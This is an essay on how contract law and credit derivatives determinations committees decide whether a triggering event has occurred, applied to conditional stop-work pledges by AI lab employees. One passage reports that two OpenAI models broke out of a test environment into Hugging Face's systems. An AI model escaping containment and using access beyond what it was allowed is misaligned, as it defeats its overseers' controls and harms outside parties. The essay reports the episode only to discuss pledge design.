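# How contract law decides whether a triggering event has occurred, and what AI lab employee pledges can borrow

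## Employee pledges and the three kinds of contract compared

Many commercial contracts contain a promise that falls due only if a stated event happens. An insurer pays if the house burns down. The buyer of a company may refuse to complete the purchase if the company's business collapses first. Lawyers and traders have spent decades working out who should decide when the parties disagree about whether the event has happened. Employees of the companies that build the most capable AI models (the "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) have begun to discuss similar promises among themselves. A conditional pledge is a promise to act, for example to stop work, only if a stated condition comes true. An employee who makes the pledge is a signatory, and the event or count that makes the promised action due is the trigger. A determination is a decision on whether the trigger has occurred,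 made by whoever has the authority to make it.

The pledges are conditional because an employee who acts alone gives up a lot and changes little. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned over AI safety in 2026, left two months before any equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The labs face a similar problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described industry leaders converging on the view that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no lab can realistically slow down alone. A promise that binds only when colleagues act too, or only when the lab has done something bad enough to justify the loss, partly answers that worry. But two hundred signatories reading the same news can reach different conclusions on different days about whether the promise has fallen due. The pledge therefore needs a determination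 that its condition has been met, so that the signatories stop work together.

### Counting heads and judging conduct

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted in May 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, sets out a detailed proposal for such a pledge. Each signatory would promise to walk away from work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab signed the same statement. The author left N and K open and wanted to survey lab staff first to learn which version, if any, they would accept. Signatories could walk away by taking a sabbatical or unpaid leave, by walking out against company policy, or by coming to work and refusing to do anything except safety research. They would sign on a website with their real names and prove where they worked, and the site would keep the names secret until the trigger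 occurred. Until then, it would publish a running tally for each lab, under labels such as "Org. A", so that people could anticipate the trigger and make plans.

That trigger is a headcount, so deciding whether it has been met takes only arithmetic, with no need for a view about AI risk or how any lab has behaved. The stoppage begins when the smallest of the labs' tallies reaches N. Suppose there were only three labs, with the proposal's illustrative tallies of 27, 98 and 125. The stoppage would begin if N were 25, but not if N were 30, however many more people signed at the other two labs.

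A headcount does need a trustworthy counter who can confirm that each name belongs to a current employee, remove people who have revoked their pledge or left, and keep the list from employers. The proposal's author doubts that a work email address can be authenticated without any risk. Someone must also fix the list of labs in advance; the author suggests seven, two of them Chinese. These are still problems of security and bookkeeping, and software may do some of the counter's work. A separate LessWrong post, *What if AI safety employees unionised*, mentions Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault in which a lawyer learns of the reports only after more than a set number of people have named the same person.

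The same post considers a different kind of trigger, in which safety staff would agree to resign together if their employer crossed stated red lines. With this trigger, somebody has to judge what the lab did and whether the wording covers it. The author thinks the wording is the hard part. The red lines must be serious enough that people would really give up unvested equity over them, but not so serious that mass resignation comes too late to matter. An employer that cared little for safety would look for readings that let it carry on without technically crossing any line. A third party could rule on the question, though the author suspects that this "potentially just passes the buck". That seems too pessimistic, because commercial parties routinely refer such questions to third parties, and it helps them when the third party has rules of evidence, a deadline and no financial stake in the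 answer.

Events in July 2026 showed what can happen without such a recipient. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside safety experts thought the episode might have crossed the threshold that OpenAI's policy calls "critical", at which the company has pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed whether the episode crossed it. A signatory whose pledge depended on that threshold would have had a serious and plausible allegation, but nobody with the authority to rule on it.

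### What lab employees have actually signed

AI lab employees have mostly signed requests. The largest is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement that had 1,171 names in one version and 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. The signers, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not promise to do anything themselves. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, saw this as a strength because people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come.

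A tally of the signatures from 28 July that thezvi reproduced gave 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google and its DeepMind lab, or 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of the staff that LinkedIn listed for each. The SpaceX lab xAI was missing. Under the May proposal, the outcome for every lab depends on the least willing one. If so few people at xAI signed a statement that required almost nothing of them, a promise to stop work that needs N people there would probably never take effect.

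Employees have made more pointed demands over military contracts, but again few conditional promises. *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than 160 Google workers and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter in February 2026 seeking limits on military AI. A union drive at Google DeepMind went further. Fortune (2026) reported that the wider campaign included "research strikes", in which staff would abstain from work on core products, and that the workers wanted an independent ethics oversight body. Such a body might one day decide whether a triggering event had occurred, but the workers were asking their employer to create it and had not agreed on an event that would start a strike.

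Lab employees do not appear to have publicly pledged to act if their lab breaks a safety commitment, though a few earlier episodes come close.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* first says the signers "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, then says they "will take this step imminently" unless the whole board resigns and reinstates Altman. Fortune (2023) reported more than 500 signers out of 700 employees, and Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) later reported at least 725 out of about 770. So lab staff will sign a pledge with a conduct trigger, at least when another company has jobs waiting for them. But no one was needed to determine whether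 this trigger had occurred, because anyone could see whether the directors had resigned, and a missing safeguard inside a lab is far less visible than that.

A 2018 dispute at Google was closer in subject. The engineer Liz Fong-Jones raised a strike fund over Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. The fund drew $115,000 from 21 current and former employees, according to *Momentum for Google employee strike builds* (2018), and Fong-Jones promised another $100,000. Accounts differ on what would trigger the strike. In Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund*, the trigger was launching Dragonfly in China without a proper privacy review. In The Register (2018), it was managers pressing the security and privacy teams to sign off. Managers could press reviewers for months without a launch, and a strike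 called at that point would look justified under the second account but premature under the first. Under either account, the donors had given money but had not promised to stop work.

In the third episode, nobody had authority to interpret a signed promise. Also in 2018, Google's Jeff Dean and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. Turner (2026), in *Why I left Google DeepMind*, argues that signers who stay at the company and keep building that AI are breaking their word. Turner considers and rejects the obvious defence, that agreeing to a contract that fails to prohibit such weapons is not the same as supporting them. Both readings have some merit. The pledge named no one to choose between them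 and specified no action for signers to take if their employer supported such weapons.

### The example pledge

A looser idea is for lab researchers to publish their personal red lines. The person to whom lovkush, in *When would you leave Anthropic*, put this replied that it would become a checkbox exercise, with people pasting in some standard statement that had no consequences. A shared text with a definite event and a definite action is harder to empty out in that way. The following one is hypothetical, and will serve as the example pledge throughout:

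> I will stop capabilities work for three months if my lab's own safety framework requires safeguard S for a model and the lab starts using that model internally before S is in place.

"Capabilities work" means work to make models more capable rather than safer. The condition borrows from promises the labs have already made, which a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment calls if-then commitments. Under these commitments, if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay the model if those protections are not ready. Because the condition uses the lab's own standard, the signatories need to agree only on whether the lab kept its rule, not on how dangerous AI is.

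Even so, whoever makes the determination has to establish that the lab had started using the model internally, that the framework required S for that model, and that S was missing on that date. People could disagree about whether a trial by five engineers is "internal use", or whether a safeguard that covers nine-tenths of staff accounts is "in place". Whether the framework required S at all may be the hardest point, because it can depend on what the model can do. The Carnegie Endowment primer warns that a model may seem to lack a dangerous capability until someone prompts it differently or gives it better tools, while another may seem to have the capability when it has only memorised similar tasks. The frameworks also differ in how much they specify in advance. Google DeepMind's, as it stood in 2024, let the company choose the protections case by case, and under a framework like that there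 might be no S to check.

Whoever decides may find that the event occurred when it did not (a false trigger) or fail to find that it occurred when it did (a missed trigger). A false trigger harms signatories first: they lose up to three months' pay and perhaps their jobs and unvested equity, and those on H-1B work visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor. The lab also loses work it was entitled to, and fewer employees sign the next pledge. After a missed trigger, signatories keep drawing their salaries, and the risk falls on anyone the unprotected model might harm, who could include colleagues, customers or the public. In many cases no harm will follow and nobody will notice the mistake.

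This gives signatories a reason to prefer missed triggers if they are the ones deciding. But people who sign such a pledge are also likely to be more worried about AI than their colleagues are, and may see violations where there are none. It is hard to say in advance which tendency would be stronger. Drafters can also deliberately favor one kind of error. The primer describes commitments with a "buffer", which take effect when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near, before it is clearly present. A buffer leads to fewer missed triggers but more false ones, and in an employee pledge the signatories would bear the consequences of the extra false triggers.

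### Three contracts with the same problem

In a credit default swap (CDS), the buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller promises to pay the buyer if a named borrower, such as a company or a government, suffers a credit event. The listed credit events include bankruptcy and failure to pay. If the swap covers $10 million of bonds and a default leaves them worth 40 cents on the dollar, the seller owes $6 million. A determinations committee (DC), a regional panel of banks and investment firms, rather than the buyer and seller, votes on whether a credit event has occurred, and its decision applies to all standard contracts at once.

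A material adverse effect (MAE) clause is part of a contract to buy a company. The buyer promises to pay an agreed price on a closing date that may be months away, and the clause lets the buyer refuse if the company suffers a serious, lasting decline in the meantime. The contract usually lists carve-outs, which are causes of harm that do not count, such as a general recession. The buyer is the first to decide whether the clause applies, and acts on that decision by refusing to close. If the seller sues, a judge decides. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), a Delaware court ruled for the buyer.

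Force majeure clauses appear in many contracts, including those for supply, construction and shipping. They excuse a party from delivering what it promised when a defined event outside its control, such as a war, a flood or a government ban, prevents delivery. That party normally declares the event itself by sending the other side a notice. A court or an arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties have agreed to obey) gets involved only if the other side disputes the notice.

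| Arrangement | Who decides | Who bears a false trigger | Who bears a missed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDS | A standing committee | The seller, who pays for a default that did not happen | The buyer, who goes unpaid after a real one |
| MAE clause | The buyer first, then a court | The company's owners, who lose the sale | The buyer, who must pay full price for a damaged company |
| Force majeure clause | The party that cannot perform, then a court or arbitrator | The customer, who goes without goods or compensation | The supplier, who owes damages for something it could not prevent |
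| Example pledge | Nobody, as worded | The signatories and the lab | Mostly people who never signed |

In the three contracts, both errors fall mainly on people with money at stake and a reason to contest the decision. A buyer of credit protection who thinks a default has gone unrecognised will complain and involve lawyers. The example pledge has no such person to contest a missed trigger. Someone harmed by a model that ran without its safeguard may never learn that there was a pledge.

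## Who may raise the question, on what evidence and by when

Somebody must ask whether a trigger has occurred before anyone can decide. In the CDS market, any party to a standard swap can put the question to the DC for its region. A clearing house (a company that stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades) can also ask if it has open positions in those swaps. Journalists can't ask, and neither can an accountant at the failing borrower. The law firm Linklaters examined these rules in *The Function, Governance and Membership of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), a review for ISDA, the trade association that publishes the standard swap terms.

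Until 2009, each buyer of credit default swap protection had to notify its own seller of a credit event and cite published evidence of it, and a mistake in the paperwork could leave the buyer unpaid. A firm that had sold protection to one counterparty and bought it from another might have to pay out on the first swap while the seller on the second denied that a credit event had occurred. Deciding the question once for the whole market removed that risk. Signatories to a pledge intend to stop work together, so they need a common answer for much the same reason.

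### Getting a question accepted

A DC considers a question only if at least one voting member agrees to, or two members if it is a "general interest question", the kind that a firm may submit anonymously. According to their change log, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *DC Rules* have allowed anonymous questions since October 2009, seven months after the first version. Most questions are now submitted anonymously. Anonymity lets a firm ask without revealing which way it has bet, and lets a bank ask about a borrower that is also its client. If the DC does not take up a question, buyers can still send individual notices to their sellers.

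The acceptance step is meant to filter out questions that matter only to one buyer and one seller. For a widely traded borrower it mostly adds delay, since everybody expects the DC to accept. Since 2012 the rules have therefore skipped it for questions that a clearing house asks about a borrower whose swaps it clears. The Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *CDS GC Meeting Minutes 1 December 2025* (2025) record a request from market participants to go further. (The market set up this governance committee in July 2025 to oversee the DCs and amend their rules.)

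A draft that followed on 23 March 2026 (Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, 2026) would rewrite section 2.2(a), the rule on notifying the committee, so that any eligible party could raise certain questions without a member's agreement. This would apply only if a clearing house handles swaps on the borrower or the borrower belongs to a traded index, and if no related question is already before the committee. Other questions would still need the agreement of one or two members, and would count as rejected if nobody took them up by 5 p.m. on the second business day.

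The drafters worried about abuse, because publishing a question can by itself move prices. At the February meeting of the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026), members wanted criteria that anyone could verify easily and a list that left out obscure names. A DC can ordinarily dismiss a question for any reason if a supermajority agrees. To guard against abuse, the draft would still let it dismiss an automatically accepted question, but only if there was too little information, the question was premature or had no good-faith basis, the asker's paperwork was inadequate, or the borrower did not qualify. Nobody could resubmit a dismissed question without new information or analysis.

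These changes do not appear to be in force. On 27 April the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) voted only to publish them for consultation, and the draft leaves its effective date blank. In late October the website of the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees still described the drafts as open for comment until 30 May and showed no adopted version. The page is out of date, so it is weak evidence, but a rule change that binds a whole market would normally appear there.

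An employee pledge could copy the low threshold for accepting a question almost unchanged. If the people screening questions were signatories, a positive answer would cost them pay, so some would be tempted not to accept an awkward question. That temptation would matter much less if any one of five members could accept the question.

Anonymity would be harder to copy. A bank that asks about a borrower is one of hundreds of traders who might have asked, but an employee who asks whether safeguard S was missing from a particular model in a particular week may be one of a dozen people who could know. A lawyer could submit the question and keep the employee's name confidential, but the lab might still identify the employee from the details.

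The CDS rule on standing would suit a pledge poorly. It gives the right to ask whether a triggering event has occurred to people with money at stake, and in the CDS market they include everyone whom a missed trigger directly hurts. Under the example pledge, a missed trigger mostly hurts people who never signed. Letting former employees and outside researchers ask would partly fix this, but it would also bring more unfounded questions, so the evidence rules would have to filter out more of them.

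### What counts as publicly available information

A DC may not deliberate on a credit event until somebody has supplied publicly available information. The standard terms define this as information that confirms any of the facts relevant to the determination and that comes from one of three places:

- at least two public sources, such as newspapers or news services, whether or not readers have to pay for them;
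- the borrower itself, or a trustee or agent that administers its debt;
- an order, notice or filing of or with a court, regulator, stock exchange or similar body.

Material from the borrower, its agents or an official file can count even if it is not yet public, but only if someone could publish it without breaking a law or a confidentiality agreement. The evidence can also leave some points unproven, such as whether a missed payment exceeded the minimum size in the contract or whether the borrower's grace period had run out.

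The words "any of the facts" set a low bar for evidence. The ISDA review describes a question from May 2023 about whether a bankruptcy credit event had occurred at Credit Suisse Group. The contract's definition of bankruptcy has several parts, one of which covers a company that becomes insolvent or cannot pay its debts. The person asking did not have to say which facts satisfied that part and sent more than a thousand pages of supporting material, leaving the DC to find whatever was relevant. Other questions arrive with too little information to answer them. The DCs have no duty to investigate, but they often write to the borrower for more information and adjourn repeatedly, without traders knowing why.

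Linklaters proposed a checklist for each type of credit event. The DC rules would list the elements to be proved and specify whether each required publicly available information or could rest on other publishable material. The asker would cite a document and page for each element. An asker who wanted the DC to infer something, such as a bank's insolvency from regulators' intervention to wind it up, would have to identify the passages that supported the inference. If any element lacked a citation, the question would not go forward, and the website would show the gap so that others could fill it.

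Some investment firms told the reviewers that the DC should look for evidence itself, because the banks on it have the contacts and the staff. Linklaters disagreed, on the grounds that the banks' trading desks remained free to make enquiries and publish what they found, and that the lawyers on the DC already had too much to do. Leaving the search to traders works in a market where somebody gains millions by proving a default. No signatory gains anything comparable from proving that a lab skipped a safeguard, so a pledge panel that waited for others to bring evidence might wait indefinitely. The panel would need at least a duty to send the lab a list of questions and publish the reply.

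The checklist suits the example pledge well. It would have three lines: the lab had started using the model internally, the framework required S for that model, and S was missing on that date. Someone submitting an allegation like the one about OpenAI's "critical" threshold in July would have documented the first facts and left the disputed one blank. But a page reference can expose a source if only six people had access to the document.

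People who raise a question often want to argue their side too. Some DC members read submissions from traders' lawyers, while others refuse, partly because a submission might contain private information that they are not allowed to consider. Linklaters would allow lawyers to make short submissions if the DC published them and let others reply. It leaned towards naming the firm the lawyers represented, with naming only the lawyers as a fallback. Naming only the lawyers would be better for employees, since a signatory who publicly argues that an employer broke its own safety rules risks losing their job.

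### The 60-day look-back

The question must also be raised in time. The DC can recognise a credit event only if it occurred no more than 60 days before the date on which the DC has both a valid request and publicly available information. Suppose a company misses a payment on 1 March, a buyer asks the DC about it on 20 April, and the first usable document surfaces on 10 May. The buyer asked within 60 days but is still too late, because the evidence took 70 days to appear.

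So a credit event can occur and still be impossible to prove. Suppose a company defaults on a private loan, and the loan agreement forbids the company and the lender to talk about it. No newspaper has reported the default, and nobody has filed anything in court. A buyer of protection could be right that the event happened and never collect. The rules allow such missed triggers in order to guard against payouts on rumour and to let everyone in the market check the same documents.

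The case of Noble Group, a commodities trader, shows what can happen when the evidence falls short. The Asian DC dismissed a question about it in August 2017. A dismissal does not decide whether the event occurred, so it bound nobody, and buyers could still try individual notices against their sellers. Participants then went back to ask the DC whether such notices would be valid, a situation the market had created the DCs to prevent. Linklaters also cites the DC's September decision on Noble as an example of how hard it can be to find public proof that a company's guarantee of someone else's debt meets the contract's definition.

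When the evidence is thin, a DC now has three unsatisfactory choices. It can dismiss the question and risk another Noble, announce that no credit event occurred when it knows only that nobody has proved one, or keep adjourning. The ISDA review proposed a fourth result, "not proven". The DC would name the facts that lacked reliable evidence. Its decision would stop individual buyers from sending notices, but anyone eligible could reopen the matter by producing more evidence. The March 2026 draft includes neither this result nor the checklist, although its rule on resubmitting dismissed questions follows a similar idea.

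A pledge needs a "not proven" verdict more than the swap market does. If the only alternative were "no", the lab could announce that its own employees had cleared it. With a "not proven" verdict that listed what was missing, such as the deployment date, colleagues would know what to look for. Signatories would also not each have to choose between stopping on a suspicion and treating the matter as closed. The drafters would have to state that the original request stops the time limit from running, because otherwise it could expire before new evidence arrived.

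### Late notice under a force majeure clause

In a force majeure dispute, the party that wants to be excused must notify the other side, usually within a stated time. A supplier whose warehouse has flooded can lose its excuse by telling the customer late, even if the flood was real and the supplier was not to blame. In *ADM v Inerco* (2026), a decision of the Commercial Court in London, a party lost the right to rely on its force majeure clause because it gave notice late, even without any prejudice to the other side from the delay.

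The effect of a late notice depends largely on how the clause is drafted. In *Bremer v Vanden Avenne* (1978), a case about American soya bean meal, the House of Lords read two notice provisions in one contract differently. The first required sellers to notify buyers "without delay", and a seller who gave notice late did not automatically lose its protection. The second set out a timetable in days, and the Lords treated compliance as essential.

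A strict rule is fair enough to suppliers, because they know about their own flooded warehouses before anyone else does and can protect themselves by sending an email. The customer also needs to know quickly whether to buy elsewhere. With a pledge, the lab knows before the signatories do when a safeguard is missing, and it has promised them nothing. If raising the question late defeated the claim, a lab could avoid the stoppage by withholding the information from its staff until the deadline had passed.

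The 60-day look-back would have the same defect. Say a lab starts using a model on 1 March without S, installs S on 20 April, and an employee in another team finds out in July. Sixty days back from July reaches no further than May, so the event is missed. Some limit is still sensible, because staff move on, records disappear, and people can't plan around a stoppage that might be required because of something that happened three years ago. It would be reasonable to give each person 30 days from learning of the event to raise the question, with an outer limit of a year from the event.

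A year would also cover the case where the lab has since put S in place. The promise in the example pledge falls due because the lab started without S, and adding S later does not undo that.

### When the lab holds the evidence

The public-evidence rule works worst for the facts that matter most to a pledge. Outsiders can usually document only the second of the three lines on the checklist, by reading the lab's published framework, and even that may depend on unpublished test results. The date staff began using a model and the state of its safeguards that day are recorded in internal logs.

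None of the three permitted kinds of evidence reliably reveals them. Two newspaper reports of a leak can satisfy the CDS rule even if both rely on the same anonymous employee. The lab's own statements are admissible and often candid, but the lab chooses what to include. Official filings may be more useful, but some are confidential. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law exempts those summaries from public records requests, so a pledge panel that followed the CDS definition could not use them.

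The swap market has met the same obstacle in private loans, and is starting to relax its requirement for public documents. In February, members of the governance committee discussed whether DC members could sign confidentiality agreements and read loan documents in a closed library, but worried that firms outside the DC would then know less than firms on it. On 7 July the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee (2026) told the DCs to draft a rule for receiving such information where the documents' terms and the law allow its disclosure to the DC or its lawyers, but no rule exists yet.

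A pledge could try three ways round the problem, the first of which is certification. The ISDA review suggested that standard loan documents could require the borrower to certify that a loan met the relevant criteria. Anyone could read the certificate, so the terms could stay private. A lab could likewise certify that S was in place for a named model from a named date. SB 53 would give that statement some legal backing, because it requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks and forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

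A lab's certification would differ from a borrower's because the lab would be vouching for its own good behavior, while a borrower certifying the terms of a loan is describing a document. The lab also has no contract with the signatories that obliges it to answer. The pledge could treat a refusal as proof that the triggering event has occurred, which would make the trigger easy to observe. But a lab might refuse because its lawyers dislike the wording, and two hundred people would then stop work even though the safeguard was in place. It is safer to treat a refusal as "not proven", at least the first time.

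The second way is to have an outsider read the confidential material and report the answer. Linklaters considered having a law firm do this for loans, but saw a serious difficulty. Everyone would depend on one firm's judgment about a point that might decide the case, and they could not challenge it. The firm also could not publish its full reasons, because the terms were confidential.

Labs have recently given outsiders enough access to make the idea practical. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within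 an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These people could probably find out whether S was missing, but they might not be able to tell the signatories. A missing safeguard may be a security weakness, which is a legitimate reason to redact the details, and even "the safeguard was absent on 1 March" might be confidential. A delay could also push the answer past a look-back period. No evaluator has agreed to answer questions for a pledge, and one might well decline, because if its finding sent hundreds of staff home, it could lose the access that the rest of its work depends on.

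Still, Linklaters' objection is weaker if the outsider's task is small. The panel could ask METR to answer yes, no or "cannot tell" on each line of the checklist, then apply the pledge's wording itself to decide whether the trigger has occurred. At OpenAI, it could put the same lines to two of the four assessors, if their scopes allowed, so that the decision did not rest on one organisation's reading. The labs would have to agree beforehand not to redact the answers, because otherwise confidential review gives signatories little they can rely on.

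Third, an employee who knows the facts can disclose them under legal protection. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers or violations, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act. Since the act requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, an employee could often lawfully report the breach described in the example pledge.

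SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out an engineer on another team who notices a problem by accident. California's older whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, helps that engineer because it protects employees generally when they report suspected breaches of law to a government agency or a superior. Under SB 53, the report may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The statute does not list a pledge panel or the pledge's other signatories as recipients.

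An employee who reveals a trade secret to a lawyer acting for the panel may not be protected. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an attorney, but only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the employee also told the lawyer in order to start a work stoppage, the lab's lawyers would argue that the immunity doesn't apply.

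European law goes further. The EU's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, a change scheduled for 2 August 2026. The directive can protect a worker who goes public if an authority has failed to act on a report within three months, or six in some cases, or if the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. A lawful disclosure of this kind could reach a pledge panel like any other published document. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, and a lab's failure to follow its own framework may not be one. Most of the people who would sign such a pledge also work outside the EU, in California or London.

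For a Californian signatory, then, the protected route is through the attorney general. If the attorney general sued, the complaint would satisfy even the CDS definition of publicly available information, because it would be a court filing. But it might not be filed until a year or more after the lab first used the model.

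## Decision by a standing committee in the credit derivatives market

Once a DC has accepted a question and published evidence to work from, its members decide the question for every firm that holds a standard swap on the borrower. Most of those firms have no seat on the committee, and some will lose millions of dollars because of the decision. They accept it because they agreed to do so before anything had gone wrong. The market took several years of improvisation to reach that agreement.

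### How traders came to agree in advance

Before 2009 a buyer usually collected on a swap by handing the seller one of the failed borrower's bonds and receiving its full face value. Buyers didn't have to own any bonds when they bought protection, so after a default many of them tried to buy the same cheap bond at once. ISDA's 2024 review explains that this rush could push up the bond's price and reduce the swap's value.

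Auctions dealt with the bond shortage. Traders bid for the borrower's bonds, and the price set how much cash each seller owed, so nobody had to find a bond to deliver. But each firm chose whether to take part only after the default, when it knew which side it was on. More than 25 auctions worked this way, according to a 2012 note by ISDA, and over 600 firms signed up to the one for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In March 2008 a US presidential working group warned of disruption if even one large firm stayed out.

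The Big Bang Protocol removed that choice in spring 2009. The 2,092 market participants that signed it agreed to settle by auction and to accept the DCs' determinations. A second protocol that summer extended the auctions to restructurings and had 2,612 signatories. Regulators had pressed for auctions as a standard term and also wanted clearing houses to stand behind the swaps. A clearing house can't balance a swap that has paid out against an identical one that hasn't. O'Malia (2025) argues in *Strengthening DC Governance* that clearing would be impossible without a single determination for the whole industry.

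The timing of that consent is worth copying. A trader who signed in 2009 could not know whether their firm would be a buyer or a seller of protection in the next disputed default. An employee who signs a pledge today doesn't know whether the trigger will come a week before their shares vest or a week after, and is more likely to accept a neutral procedure now than once the date is known. The comparison is imperfect, because a ruling that the trigger has occurred costs a signatory pay whenever it comes, while a trader might gain from one.

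A DC rules on a company's debts without the company's consent, and a credit event does not necessarily mean that the company is in default under its own loans. A pledge panel could likewise decide what the signatories owed one another without the lab's permission, and it could find that the trigger had occurred without accusing the lab of breaking any law.

### Who sits on a DC and how it votes

Each of the five regional DCs has up to ten dealers (the banks that quote prices to buy and sell swaps) and up to five other firms, such as hedge funds and asset managers. Dealers qualify by how much they trade, and the other firms by their size, for example by managing at least $1 billion. Clearing houses attend without a vote.

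Seats on the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (DCs) have become hard to fill. By April 2024, most DCs had nine dealers and three other firms. Members told ISDA's reviewers that the work took a lot of staff time at short notice and that they worried about lawsuits and investigations. Under the DC rules, a firm that twice misses a meeting with a binding vote during its term loses its seat on every DC, which stops members from turning up only when they have money at stake.

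The DC secretary puts the question into a standard form and can break it into parts, such as whether a change to a company's debt resulted from its worsening finances. The members then have to establish the facts, interpret the definition in the contract and apply it. They nearly always send lawyers. Some people told the reviewers that this had made the process legalistic, but Linklaters thought it a strength and rejected the idea of letting DCs consider how the product is "supposed to work". A pledge panel would also be tempted to look beyond the pledge's wording. If it could consider whether the lab had behaved recklessly, as well as whether safeguard S was missing, signatories could no longer predict its decision from the text they had signed.

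Either answer needs 80% of the votes cast. On a full committee that means 12 of 15, so ten dealers voting together still need two of the other firms. ISDA's 2012 note gives this as a reason for the threshold, since members often hold the swaps they rule on. Empty seats weaken this protection. With eight dealers and three other firms, a supermajority is nine votes, so the dealers need only one of the other firms.

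By March 2012 the DCs had considered more than 900 questions and decided about 96% of them unanimously, mostly because the answers were obvious. Reluctance to dissent may also explain some of the agreement. Several people told the 2024 reviewers that members were reluctant to cast a minority vote because other traders had accused past dissenters of voting for their own profit. The reviewers heard no suggestion that anyone had voted against their real opinion, but thought the wish for unanimity made hard cases take longer.

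### What happens when the vote falls short

If neither answer reaches 80%, three independent experts decide. They come from a standing pool of senior barristers, judges and people with at least ten years in senior legal, commercial or academic posts. A DC cannot admit anyone who works for a member firm or did so in the previous three years. For each case the members choose the panel unanimously if they can. If they can't, they may strike out names by an 80% vote, and the secretary draws the rest at random.

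Written arguments are normally due seven business days after the referral, and the decision is due five business days later. Any ISDA member can submit a brief, whether or not it sits on the DC, and the secretary publishes the briefs. The reviewers may consider only information that was available when the DC voted. If relevant new information turns up, the DC can take the question back and vote again.

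Under the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020), each of the panel's three reviewers must pick one of the competing answers "without alteration". The answer that at least two of them consider better becomes the decision, regardless of the size of the DC's majority.

ISDA's *DC Rules July 24 2009 Version* (2009) required all three reviewers to agree before they could overturn an answer that had won more than 60% but less than 80% of a Determinations Committee's votes. If the answer had won 60% or less, two of the three were enough. The committees replaced the unanimity requirement in October 2020, and their change log shows no later amendment to that part of the rules.

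A single vote could make a large difference under the old rule. In 2009 a DC voted nine to six that the Mexican cement company CEMEX had not gone through a restructuring. Because the majority was exactly 60%, two of the three reviewers could overturn the decision, and the panel did so, according to a later ISDA Q&A. If one more committee member had voted "no", all three reviewers would have had to agree to overturn it.

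The committee's majority arguably deserves some weight, since agreement among ten of 15 specialists is probably informative. But if those ten hold similar positions in the swap, their agreement is much weaker evidence about the contract. The present rule makes it unnecessary to work out which situation the panel is in.

The DC automatically adopts the review panel's answer, which binds the market as a DC vote would. If the panel misses its deadline, the process starts again with a new panel. A question that reaches review therefore always gets an answer. A pledge with a voting panel but no second stage could not guarantee one.

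### Ardagh, 2025

The committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa needed nearly all of this machinery for Ardagh Packaging Finance, part of a group that makes glass and metal packaging. The case was the first that any DC had referred to outside experts in almost a decade. It affected more than $3.5 billion of swaps in about 1,100 contracts, according to Jones Day's *Important Guidance on Restructuring Credit Event Triggers Under ISDA Definitions*. (Jones Day was the law firm for the members who voted "yes".)

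The group wanted to replace three sets of notes that it could not comfortably repay. Holders of the secured notes would receive new, lower-ranking debt, and holders of the unsecured notes and the PIK notes would receive shares in a company. On 28 July 2025 the group announced a support agreement with many of the holders. By 13 August, holders of 99% of the secured notes, 99% of the unsecured notes and 82% of the PIK notes had joined it.

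Ardagh could change the notes if at least 90% of each set consented. Otherwise it might have to ask a court to approve the deal or find some other route. On 14 August the DC decided, by a supermajority, that no restructuring had occurred. Even the lawyers who later argued for "yes" accepted that answer, because in August the group had not settled on a route and one possible route required a court's approval.

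Ardagh formally asked the holders for their consent on 29 September and completed the whole deal on 12 November. Between those dates, traders repeatedly asked the DC the same question, each time as of a later date. A swap pays only for a credit event within its term, so a difference of a few weeks can determine whether a buyer collects. The committee voted on 18 November, and the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision* (2025) lists each firm's vote.

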